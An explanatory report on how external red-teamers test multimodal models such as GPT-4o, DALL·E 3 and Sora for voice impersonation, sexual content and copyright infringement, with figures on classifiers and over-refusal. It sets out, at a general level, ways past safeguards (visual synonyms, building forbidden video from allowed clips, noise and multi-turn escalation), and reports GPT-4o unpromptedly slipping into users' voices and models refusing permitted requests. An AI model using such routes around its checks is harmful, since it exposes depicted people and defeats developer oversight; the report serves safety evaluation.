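# External red-teaming of multimodal AI models for impersonation, sexual content and copyright infringement

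## What is tested, and what stands between a request and an output

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or product by people who do not work for its developer. They try to make the system do things the developer has forbidden, and report what worked. The testing sometimes also reveals behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI that can hold a spoken conversation, on rare occasions answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's are the most detailed on this subject, but they are the company's account of its own products.

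GPT-4o is a multimodal model, meaning it takes in or produces more than one of text, images, audio and video. Testers probe such models for risks including impersonation, sexual content and copyright infringement.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish who does the testing from how it is done. Internal red teams are the developer's own staff. They can test first to find where external testers should concentrate, and they can do work that legal or intellectual-property concerns make impractical for anyone else. External testers bring knowledge that the company may lack, and they have less of a stake in a good result. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts and assess the replies. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another AI model, produces the prompts, and a classifier may grade the replies.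 Developers often combine the two methods by having people find a weakness and a model then generate many variations on it.

Results also depend on whether testers work with the model or the product, which is the model plus the software, filters and interface around it. GPT-4o at release could still slip into the wrong voice, but a separate program compared its speech with the approved voices and ended the conversation if they didn't match. Someone testing the model alone would correctly report a flaw, while someone testing the app would correctly report almost none. For GPT-Live, the voice model that OpenAI released in July 2026, internal and external testers worked without system-level safeguards and started before the model had any safety training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

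### The path of an image request

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a photorealistic picture of a named film star leaning on a famous make of sports car. Several safeguards, together called the safety stack, stand between that request and a picture. OpenAI has rearranged the stack with each generation of its image products, so the safeguards differ between products.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that works from pictures as well as text. OpenAI treated the chat model's ability to refuse to call the generator as its first line of defence. A tester who gets a refusal at this point learns only about the chat model's training, not about the layers behind it.

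Requests can reach an image model by more than one route. According to OpenAI's guide *Image generation*, programmers can call the image model directly or call a chat model that uses the generator as a tool. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers of that earlier image model used both ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. The safeguards on these two routes sometimes differed, so the results could differ too. A finding is hard to interpret unless the tester notes which route produced it.

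The next safeguard is the input classifier, a program that checks whether a request breaks the rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a product in which a language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator, and a second safety model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures. The system also analyses pictures and text together, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine to produce a harmful edit. Testers learn which wordings get past these checks. Adversarial testing of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that some innocent words, which OpenAI calls visual synonyms, could produce a forbidden picture. The company took the finding as evidence that input classifiers are not enough by themselves.

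In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT then rewrote the request. It expanded short prompts into detailed ones, removed the names of public figures and made branded goods generic. The rewritten prompt would have described the film star only as an actor and the car only as a car. In one published example, a prompt that named LeBron James reached the image model as a prompt about a professional basketball player. This layer is unusually easy to inspect because the rewritten prompt can be returned with the image. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to DALL·E 3 on its cloud service, shows this, and OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for its API, lists an optional field for it. Testers can compare the original and rewritten prompts to work out whether the rewriter or the image model made a picture harmless. OpenAI does not list rewriting among the safeguards of its 2025 and 2026 image products, and in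 2025 it stopped trying to block adult public figures altogether, so the film star's name might now reach the image model unchanged.

Then the model generates the picture. What it can draw depends partly on its training data, from which OpenAI filters some explicit material, and partly on later training in how to respond. Testing this layer with the others switched off shows what would reach users if every filter failed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much of that output would break the company's rules. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to break those rules, and 685 of the images (22.0%) broke them. The share was 6.7% in the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws and is trained to turn bad requests into acceptable ones.

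The output classifier checks the finished picture, so clever wording alone does not defeat it. However, OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3 at first did badly on pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The company cleaned up the training labels, pasted small offensive patches into harmless training images and had the classifier check three crops of each picture. With these and other changes, detection on a set of 64 hard cases rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. A tester probing this layer looks for the kinds of image it misses, whatever the prompt.

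After the user has the picture, developers continue to review patterns of use and act against accounts. They also attach marks of origin to outputs, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Some of these measures are added after launch. OpenAI added a watermark to supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, about three weeks after release, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Testers who work before release can learn little about these measures because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, pre-release versions may lack the live product's enforcement.

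How much each layer contributes depends on the type of content. When OpenAI tested Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, with prompts designed to produce hateful images, 87.7% resulted in a safe image and the stack blocked 11.9%. With sexual prompts, only 10.4% resulted in a safe image, the stack blocked 89.1%, and about one in 200 got through. The product therefore relies almost entirely on blocking to prevent sexual images, which makes the classifiers the obvious target for testers.

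### Speech and video

A system can inspect a finished image before showing it to the user, but with live speech the user hears the start of a sentence before the model has produced the end.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text classifier over transcripts of what the user and the model said. Transcripts let a company reuse years of work on text, but they capture only the words, so an imitation of someone's voice and a reply in the approved voice can have the same transcript. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that compared the model's voice with the approved one as it spoke, and filters that detected music in the output. Background noise, echoes and interruptions, which have no counterpart in text, also seemed to weaken the model's safeguards during testing, though the evidence was anecdotal.

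GPT-Live can listen and talk at the same time, and OpenAI checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Testers of live speech therefore have to record whether a reply was interrupted and, if so, how much of it had already been spoken.

Video combines these difficulties. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on prompts, output frames, written scene descriptions and audio transcripts for Sora 2, the company's video and audio model of September 2025. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes checks across "multiple video frames". If such a check samples only some frames, it can miss a brief violation. A sequence can also convey something that no single frame does, such as a real person appearing to give an invented speech. The scene descriptions and transcripts may catch some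 of this. Testers therefore need to try brief events and misleading combinations of picture and sound, as well as the still images they would try on an image model.

### The three risks

Impersonation can involve a voice or a face. Unauthorised voice generation means producing speech in any voice the developer has not approved, including the user's own. A likeness is a recognisable depiction of a real person's face, body or voice. Voices and faces need different tests because a product can limit its speech to a few approved voices, but an image generator limited to a fixed set of approved faces would be of little use.

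Sexual content covers three categories that developers treat very differently. Sexual material involving fictional adults is largely a matter of company policy. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and in many jurisdictions the term includes AI-generated imagery. The law on CSAM also limits what testers may attempt.

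For copyright, testers look for near-copies of existing works, for protected characters and for artistic style. Near-copies can come from memorisation, in which a model retains training examples closely enough to reproduce them. A protected character can raise a legal problem even in a new scene. Copyright often does not protect style, but OpenAI made both DALL·E 3 and the 2025 image generator refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which it explained as a conservative response to concerns among artists. A tester who obtains such a picture has shown that a company rule failed, but may not have found infringement.

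The main difficulty in testing for impersonation and copyright infringement is that an output doesn't show whether its maker had permission. Two identical clips of a woman recommending a shampoo may differ only in whether the woman shown agreed to it. A drawing of a famous cartoon mouse may come from a stranger or from the studio that owns the character. OpenAI calls the unauthorised use of likeness "highly context dependent", and no classifier can determine permission from the pixels alone. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) poses part of the same problem, because the image shows nudity but not whether the person consented. A product that bars all erotic imagery, as OpenAI's 2025 image generator aimed to do, can mostly avoid having to judge consent to sexual images, but a product that allows adult content can't.

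Because a program cannot readily check consent or legal rights, developers use rules that it can check instead. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to approved voices. At launch, Sora 2 blocked real people except users who had opted in through a consent feature called cameos, and it did not make videos of public figures from text prompts. Under another rule, requests for a living artist's style were refused whatever the user's reason. Testers can establish whether these rules hold, but whether the rules match consent or legal rights is a separate question. Sometimes they will not. A blanket rule also blocks people who have permission, and OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate every combination when designing its copyright safeguards for DALL·E 3.

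In its published results for Images 2.5, OpenAI gives sexual content its own category and puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other". Neither these results nor those for Sora 2 include a category for copyright.

### Recall, precision and over-refusal

Three measures describe how well a safeguard works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests break the rules, and a safeguard blocks 90 of those along with 30 requests that do not break the rules.

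- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the safeguard catches. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that truly violate the rules. Here it is 90 out of 120, or 75%.
- Over-refusal is the blocking of what the rules allow. Here it affects 30 of the 900 permitted requests, or 3.3%.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 requests break the rules and the safeguard's error rates stay the same. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 33 of the other 990, so its precision drops to 21%. Violations are much more common in red-team datasets than in ordinary traffic, so precision on a red-team dataset is a poor predictor of precision in the product.

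A developer can usually increase recall by accepting more over-refusal. The 2025 image generator used a classifier to sort uploaded pictures into three groups: those with a photorealistic child, those with a photorealistic adult and those with neither. It caught 97% of the children, but about one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. OpenAI chose to count doubtful cases as children because, for this risk, missing a child is far worse than rejecting an adult's photograph.

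The tradeoff is less clear for the stack as a whole. On conversations from external red-teamers, the classifiers alone kept the same product from producing a violating image 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but it also raised the share of acceptable requests that the product refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts that imitated ordinary use, that share was under 1% with or without the chat model's refusals, so most of the extra refusals affected borderline requests. OpenAI's head of model behaviour, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, described the launch as part of a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas. Users now make 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean four million errors a week.

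In the Images 2.0 test, the prompt check caught 77.2% of the 685 violating pictures and the image check caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27. If the two checks' errors had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have escaped both, so the result is a mild hint that they tend to miss the same ones. An automated grader decided which pictures counted as violations, by a consensus of ten judgements, and any mistakes it made affect these figures.

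A product's safety depends on how many violating pictures the model makes, as well as on the share that the checks catch. In thinking mode, the two checks together caught 87.5% of violating pictures, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. But the model made far fewer violating pictures in thinking mode, so 99.2% of its outputs were safe or blocked, compared with 99.1% in standard mode.

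## Choosing the testers and giving them access

Red-teaming finds the failures that testers think to look for, plus a few they find by accident, so the results depend heavily on decisions the developer makes before testing begins. OpenAI's white paper of November 2024, by Ahmad and colleagues, describes those decisions in order. It calls an effort to test a particular model, product or issue a "campaign".

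### What to look for

A campaign begins with a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong. For each area of testing, the white paper recommends asking what the risk is, who might suffer from it, and who or what might cause it. With a voice model, for example, a fraudster might use a recording of a young man to imitate him in a call to his grandmother and ask for money. A tester working from that scenario will give the model recordings and ask it to copy the voices.

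However, no fraudster was involved when GPT-4o imitated its own users' voices. A tester would notice this only by holding fairly ordinary conversations and listening to the voice as well as the words, which testers have no reason to do if the threat model lists only malicious people.

Developers draw up the threat model from early test results, problems with previous models and the uses they expect. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), external testers can later refine or expand the priorities set by the company's own teams. OpenAI followed this order for its 2025 image generator. Testing in-house first saves external testers time, but they then start from the company's idea of what is risky.

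### Who takes part

The threat model determines what kind of testers the campaign needs. For GPT-4, its 2023 language model, OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in how images portray people. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest considering testers' age, gender, education, location and language. Testers can be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and a developer can also invite the public to compete for prizes.

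OpenAI draws individual testers from its Red Teaming Network, which it opened to applicants in 2023. It looked for members with expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI. That makes sense for impersonation and copyright, where much of the skill is in recognizing who or what has been copied. Someone who grew up with a singer's records may notice an imitation that a programmer would miss.

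Members can contribute as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI said that it would emphasise new perspectives when choosing people for later campaigns. Someone who takes part so rarely has little chance to become good at getting round safeguards, but specialist firms can supply that skill. OpenAI has also used Scale AI, an American company that prepares data and tests models for AI developers.

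The call listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to linguistics. The GPT-4o system card lists the same 26 fields, in the same order, as those in which its testers reported expertise, which suggests that testers picked them from a form. The list includes law, child safety and biometrics, which are all relevant to the three risks, but not music, acting or visual art. It also does not show how many testers knew each field, so law could be listed because of one lawyer among a hundred testers.

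### Which version they test

A developer saves many snapshots of a model during its development and has to decide which ones outsiders will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access.

| What testers receive | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-release model without safeguards | What the model is beginning to be able to do, early enough to influence its safety training | The model is harder to use and may not show its full abilities. Its behaviour also differs from the finished product's. |
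| A pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals work, and what abilities later training has added | How safe the product will be once the remaining safeguards are in place |
| A pre-release model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | Whether at least some of the filters around the model work | Enforcement against users, and other measures that exist only in the live product |
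| The released product | How the complete system behaves for users, including detection and enforcement | The chance to fix a problem before users meet it |

Which version of the model to give testers depends partly on timing. A flaw found in an early snapshot may be gone by release, which leaves the developer nothing to act on. The developer may have only days to fix a flaw found in the final version. It may also need to set up separate equipment to run raw models.

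One solution is to test more than once. The early tests of GPT-Live gave OpenAI a baseline, and two more rounds followed as the company improved the safeguards. The baseline showed that sexual content, for example, needed work, while the model's behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation already complied with policy. Without it, OpenAI could not have told whether good behaviour in a later round came from the safety training or had been there all along. But all three rounds tested the model alone, so they give little evidence of whether the product's live checks would catch a bad reply.

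### Interface, instructions and records

The interface affects both what testers can try and who can take part. Testers who can program can use an API to send hundreds of requests automatically. The consumer product shows testers what users will experience. Specialised feedback platforms can display several outputs from the same prompt side by side, which helps because a generative model may respond to a prompt acceptably nine times and badly the tenth. These platforms can also limit testers to fixed tasks, which produces tidier data but leaves less room to explore.

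A video product's interface can be a source of risk. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes tests of the company's first video generator in which testers used both the text box and the tools for extending, altering and blending clips. They found that they could start from an output the system had allowed and develop it into material that no single prompt would produce. They could not have discovered this with access only to the text box.

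Testers' instructions can describe the model, its known weaknesses and its existing safeguards. They also explain how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to write up results. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions, while more structured campaigns specify the subjects and threat models in advance. Testers who know about the safeguards can spend their limited hours on likely weak points, but their success rate is then a poorer guide to how often an uninformed user would succeed.

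Testers usually record each finding in a set format, typically with the prompt and output or the whole conversation, a category, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons are important because severity is partly a matter of judgement. For example, one tester might rate a fake photograph of a politician in a nightclub as low risk, while another, from a country where such a picture could end a career, rates it as high. The ratings alone would look inconsistent, but the reasons would show that the harm depends on where the picture circulates.

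OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the finding. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external testers may disagree with the company about what is acceptable. The company considers the testers' views when it makes the decision.

### The four phases of the GPT-4o campaign

GPT-4o is the best-documented case. From early March to late June 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Their testing covered illegal erotic content, impersonation, copyright and many other subjects, such as bias and scientific knowledge.

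Ten testers started with early snapshots of the model, which was still in development. It accepted speech and text and replied in both, but each test consisted of one request and one reply. Testers could learn whether the model would, for example, copy a recorded voice when asked directly, but not whether its voice would drift over a long conversation or whether a user could lead it step by step towards something it would refuse at the outset.

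In the second phase, 30 people tested snapshots with early safeguards. The model now accepted images too, and testers could hold multi-turn conversations. They could show it a photograph and ask aloud who was in it, then try another approach if it refused. Failures also became more informative, because they now showed that a safeguard had not worked.

The third phase had 65 testers, better safeguards and a model that could produce images as well as speech and text. It was the only phase in which testers could check GPT-4o's image output for real people's faces, sexual pictures or protected characters. Like the testers in the first two phases, they used an internal OpenAI tool. Their results could not establish how safe the public image generator would be, because OpenAI released it only in March 2025, after a separate campaign.

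For the fourth phase, 65 people used candidates for the final model through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app. They spoke to the model in real time and could show it video, and it answered in speech. Unlike in the single exchanges of the first phase, testers could interrupt the model, talk over it or use it in a noisy room. They reviewed and labelled the conversations afterwards in the internal tool. Testers could not use the app to find out what would happen when other companies built GPT-4o into their own software. OpenAI was still running external tests of the API when it published the system card in August 2024.

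The group grew as the model approached release, so most testers worked on versions with safeguards. Only ten people took part in the first phase, and none of them could test images or longer conversations. The four phases had 170 places in total, so if there were close to 100 testers, many must have taken part more than once. Those testers would have known how the model tended to behave by the end, but they may also have been slower to notice oddities they had grown used to.

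### Who tested the other products

For Sora, OpenAI used testers in nine countries, who tested more than 15,000 generations from September into December 2024, the month OpenAI published the system card. An earlier group had tested a version without production safeguards at the start of the year. In the card, OpenAI thanks 20 testers by name, as well as Scale AI. Naming people is unusual and useful, since it lets outsiders look up their expertise. However, outsiders cannot work out how much each person did, because OpenAI does not say how many people Scale AI supplied.

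Testers for the 2025 image generator came from the same two kinds of source, the Red Teaming Network and Scale AI. OpenAI let them develop their own ways around the safeguards and collected thousands of adversarial conversations. It did not publish the number of testers, their countries or their languages.

The Sora 2 card is less clear about who the testers were. In the overview, OpenAI says it worked with "internal red teamers" to identify new challenges, but the red-teaming section describes "external testers" from its network. Both groups may have taken part, but the card does not explain how they divided the work or how many people were involved. The topics listed for the external testers include sexual content and the use of people's likenesses but not copyright, although the list may not be complete.

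For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine some images, in addition to running its automated tests. Neither the Images 2.0 system card nor the Images 2.5 system card describes external red-teaming for impersonation, sexual content or copyright infringement. OpenAI may still have arranged such testing, since a system card need not list everything a company did.

Google's published accounts are shorter, and "red-teaming" in them does not always mean work by outsiders. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialist internal teams and "recruited internal participants" tested that image generator. Staff recruited from elsewhere in the company bring other backgrounds and can see confidential material without a special contract, but they work for the developer, so this was not external red-teaming. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), for a video model released in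 the same month, describes a mix of internal and external specialist teams. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card*, for an earlier video model, lists reviews by independent outside experts separately from its red-teaming.

Google's 2026 wording leaves more doubt about whether the testers were external. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that creates and edits video with sound, says that the human red-teamers were specialists "outside of the model development team". Such specialists have no personal stake in the model's launch date, but they may still be Google employees. The card also describes automated red-teaming at scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card, for an image model, mentions red-teaming and a partnership with internal safety teams.

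OpenAI's disclosures have also become less detailed. It gave the size of each testing phase for GPT-4o, but for GPT-Live, two years later, it said only that internal and external testers worked "across languages". This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the testers suited the product, though it does not mean that the newer testing was worse.

### Pay, confidentiality and independence

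External testers may have less of a stake in a good result than staff do, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI selects and pays the testers in its Red Teaming Network, has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and decides which of their findings go into the system card.

Pay is probably the smaller problem. Only people who could afford to work for free would do unpaid testing, and the white paper treats fair compensation as a protection for testers. OpenAI says it pays members for their time, which gives them no direct reason to report more flaws or fewer. Some members might be more tactful because they hope to be invited again. A firm that sells other services to the same developer has more business to lose.

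Confidentiality limits what the public can learn from external red-teaming. Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network may publish their own research, but their work on a campaign often remains confidential indefinitely. OpenAI says it has published many of the findings itself in system cards and blog posts. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that revealing a little-known way round the safeguards could help people misuse a model. That is a good reason to withhold a working method, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of testers or the share of attempts that succeeded, since neither would help an attacker much.

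Outsiders also cannot tell whether the testers agree with the company's account of their work. The Sora card states that taking part does not mean endorsing OpenAI's deployment plans or policies. This protects testers from appearing to approve a launch they may have opposed, but leaves their opinions of it unknown. OpenAI's call for network members describes the work as a complement to third-party audits, and the white paper says that red-teaming needs to be accompanied by thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for what testers discover.

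Early access can create a conflict of interest. Testers see a product before their competitors do, which Ahmad and colleagues recognise as a possible advantage in research or business. In its call for testers, OpenAI tries to avoid this by asking for people without conflicts. That rule is hard to apply to likeness and copyright, because the people who know most about them include actors, illustrators and record companies, many of whom have a direct interest in what the model can do. Excluding them would leave the campaign with less expertise, but including them would give interested parties an early look at the product.

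### Harm to testers

Testers have to think like abusers and look at what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues say that this work can reduce testers' productivity or cause them psychological harm, and that the danger is especially worrying for members of marginalised groups. They call for fair pay, mental health support and informed consent.

The risk to testers may be greater with multimodal models than with text models. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o partly because it might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in writing, and the people who test that restriction hear whatever gets through. In an image or video campaign on sexual deepfakes, testers may repeatedly see a real person degraded. A signature at the start would not be enough for informed consent, since nobody can know beforehand exactly what a new model will produce. Testers also need to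 be able to drop a topic without losing the job.

Automated red-teaming can reduce the exposure by leaving people only the unclear cases to examine. The white paper predicts that better automated methods will cut the time people spend reviewing undesirable content. It is hard to judge how well developers protect their testers in practice. The external red-teaming sections of the GPT-4o, Sora and Sora 2 cards contain no information on pay or psychological support.

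### The protest by Sora's early artists

OpenAI also gave artists, designers and filmmakers access to Sora before its release. Over nine months, it collected feedback from more than 300 users in over 60 countries. They made more than 500,000 requests, while the red-teamers tested about 15,000 generations.

In November 2024 some of these artists put a page online that let anyone generate videos with Sora. In an open letter, they objected that hundreds of artists were testing the tool and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. They added that OpenAI had to approve any video before they could share it, and that the programme seemed to be more about publicity than creative expression. OpenAI suspended access within hours. It replied that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

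The Sora system card, which OpenAI published about two weeks later, supports part of the artists' complaint. It says that early users' data informed improvements in how well the model followed safety rules and was one of three sources of prompts for OpenAI's safety evaluations. OpenAI therefore used the artists' work for testing, even if they had no duty to test anything. According to the card, the artists also influenced the product by explaining how a visible watermark interfered with their work. OpenAI then let paying users download videos without one, but kept the hidden metadata that records a video's origin.

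## Testing for voice impersonation

A model that talks can misuse voices in three ways. It can clone a voice on request, for example when a user plays it a recording of a colleague and asks for a message in that colleague's voice. It can drift into an unapproved voice without being asked. It can also identify a speaker from a recording, which involves no imitation but could help someone who secretly recorded a stranger on a train find out who the stranger was.

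Testers need to look for each failure separately, because a safeguard against one may not prevent another. A model that refuses every request to clone a voice can still drift into another voice without being asked, and a program that checks the model's own voice will not detect when the model identifies a stranger by their voice.

### Why a model can slip into the user's voice

Older voice assistants used one program to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a reply and a third to read the reply aloud. The third program received only text, so it could not copy the user's voice. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o end to end, meaning that a single neural network takes in the user's speech and produces the spoken answer. The model therefore has access to the sound of the user's voice when it predicts the next sound.

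Continuing a recording is also a common way to clone a voice on purpose. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Turkish speech model, describes earlier systems that treat a short clip as the start of a recording and generate the rest. GPT-4o's approved voices work in a similar way. OpenAI puts a sample of the chosen voice in the system message (the instructions that come before a conversation) and has trained the model to answer in that voice.

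During a call, the model therefore has at least two voices it could continue, the sample's and the user's, and the user's takes up more of the conversation with every turn. This would explain why the model sometimes slips into the user's voice, though OpenAI's system card does not give a cause. In an example described by The Decoder, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. If this explanation is right, training can make these slips rarer but is unlikely to eliminate them, because the model needs the same ability to continue a voice in order to speak in its approved one.

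### How testers look for each failure

To test for cloning on request, testers give the model a recording and ask it to say something new in that voice. They can vary the speaker, the language, the reason they give and the length of the recording. Saygili and colleagues got their best clones from 20 to 30 seconds of audio, so a tester who tries only a five-second clip may conclude that a model is bad at cloning when it just needed a longer recording.

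Drift is harder to test for because no particular request causes it, so testers have to vary the conditions of long, ordinary conversations. These conditions include the noise and interruptions that seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards in general. A tester might hold the same conversation once in a quiet room, once next to a running tap and once while talking over the model. A second person chatting in the background would add another voice that the model could pick up.

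Testing in languages other than English requires people who speak them well. Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes had a non-native accent in these languages. OpenAI treats the accent as a possible source of bias, but it also makes drift harder to detect, because someone who does not know the language may not be able to tell whether the model has changed its accent or its voice.

OpenAI distinguishes between identifying a speaker by voice and identifying the source of a quotation. If an ordinary person recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln. If a celebrity reads out a random sentence, it should refuse to say who is speaking. It may also name a speaker when the recording makes clear who it is. Testers need examples of all three cases, because a model that refused every question about recordings would correctly refuse to identify the celebrity but would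 also wrongly refuse to identify the Lincoln quotation.

OpenAI also checked whether the user's accent affected the model's safety behaviour. It ran a set of conversations in three of its preset voices and in 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries. The model was about equally consistent in what it refused and accepted across the voices. This is good evidence about English accents, but the test did not include other languages. The test also used synthetic versions of the speakers' voices, which may lose some of what makes an accent hard to understand.

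### How a program compares two voices

A tester can judge a few clips by ear, but a product needs a program to check the voice during every call. OpenAI does not describe how GPT-4o's check works. Such programs usually start by removing silences and cutting the recording into short pieces. A neural network called the encoder then turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train the encoder to produce similar vectors for clips of the same person, whatever the person is saying.

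The program then calculates how similar two vectors, a and b, are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the result. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

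Finally, the program compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would classify these two vectors as coming from the same person. It can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two clips of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

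These programs can be very accurate on ordinary speech and much less accurate on performed speech. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) cites a test of one widely used encoder on ten voice actors playing different characters. The equal error rate was 2.6% when the actors kept to one style and 25.1% when they changed style, compared with 0.81% on a standard collection of celebrity recordings. The programs may have similar difficulty recognising a voice assistant when it whispers or acts out a bedtime story.

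Kato's own study tested how well encoders could identify which of 1,168 Japanese voice actors a recording came from, using about 63 hours of recordings. Even the best combination of encoders picked the wrong actor about 2.6% of the time, and adjusting the scores did not fix this. Trained voices are similar to one another, and each actor can produce many different ones.

The program did worse on cloned voices. With a general-purpose English encoder, it matched about half of the clones of people outside the group to an actor in it. At the same threshold, it missed 32% of one system's clones of the actors themselves, because synthetic speech tends to score lower than real recordings of the same person. Raising the threshold would lead to fewer false accusations but more missed clones of the actors. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%.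 Kato concludes that such a program can help detect clones but should not be used alone to enforce rules.

Human listeners are not a perfect standard either. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listening tests remain the best measure of a clone because automatic scores often miss rhythm, emotion or emphasis. But Kato also cites an experiment with 798 regular viewers of an online performer who appears as an animated character. When they heard the performer's voice paired with someone else's, 56% thought both voices belonged to the same person. The experiment had only one trial per condition, but it suggests that people who know a voice can be too ready to hear it in someone else's.

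### GPT-4o's results

GPT-4o's check has an easier task than Kato's because it only has to test whether the model's speech matches the preset voice for that conversation, without identifying who else the voice might belong to.

In internal tests, OpenAI measured a recall of 1.0 in English and in other languages, and a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorised voice generation was minimal.

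The recall figure supports that conclusion, with some caveats. OpenAI counts only "meaningful" deviations, but does not define the word or say how many clips it tested. Other preset voices and recordings of people may be easier to catch than a voice that changes halfway through a sentence. The user may also hear a little of a wrong voice before the program catches it.

The precision figures are harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not say how many normal conversations the test included. Suppose it tested 1,000 conversations in which the voice deviated and 1,000 normal ones. With a recall of 1.0, the program catches all 1,000 deviations. If precision is 0.96, those 1,000 are 96% of all alarms, so there are about 1,042 alarms, of which 42 are false. The program would then wrongly stop about 42 of the 1,000 normal conversations, or 4.2%.

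Suppose that in real use only one conversation in 10,000 deviates. Out of a million conversations, 100 deviate and the program catches them all. But it also stops 4.2% of the other 999,900, about 42,000 conversations, so only about one alarm in 420 is real.

A product that cut off one normal call in 24 would greatly annoy its users, so the real test probably had a different mix of normal and deviating conversations. If it had 100 normal conversations for every deviating one, the same precision would mean a false-alarm rate of 0.042%. The program would then wrongly stop about 420 conversations in a million, and roughly one alarm in five would be real. The published precision is therefore compatible with both a nearly unusable product and a good one. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may end more non-English conversations than necessary, which it calls a problem of quality and usability.

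Saygili and colleagues use a simpler check. They store a pitch range for each of their two built-in voices and reject speech outside it. The range for the female voice is about 200 to 239 hertz, so the check would catch a switch to a deep male voice but would probably miss a switch to another woman's voice with a similar pitch.

On speaker identification, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it released. The share of improper requests that the model correctly refused rose from 0.83 to 0.98. The share of legitimate requests that it correctly answered rose from 0.70 to 0.83. (OpenAI describes these as gains of 14 and 12 points, although the figures differ by 15 and 13, presumably because of rounding.)

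The improvement in both figures matters because OpenAI could have raised the refusal figure alone by training the model to refuse more often, but that would probably have lowered the other. The released model still failed on about one legitimate request in six, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. It also mishandled about one improper request in 50, which is more serious because the person on the recording has no say in the matter.

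### Turning text tests into speech tests

Developers have large collections of written prompts for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. Recording people reading them all would be slow, so OpenAI converted the prompts to speech with a program such as Voice Engine, its own voice-cloning model. It played the audio to GPT-4o, transcribed the answers and scored the transcripts with the program it used for written answers. To test for voice cloning, it examined the audio of the answers.

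This let OpenAI compare GPT-4o's results on the same tests in text and speech. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and avoided unnecessary refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. Most of the safety training on text therefore carried over to speech, at least when the speech was clear.

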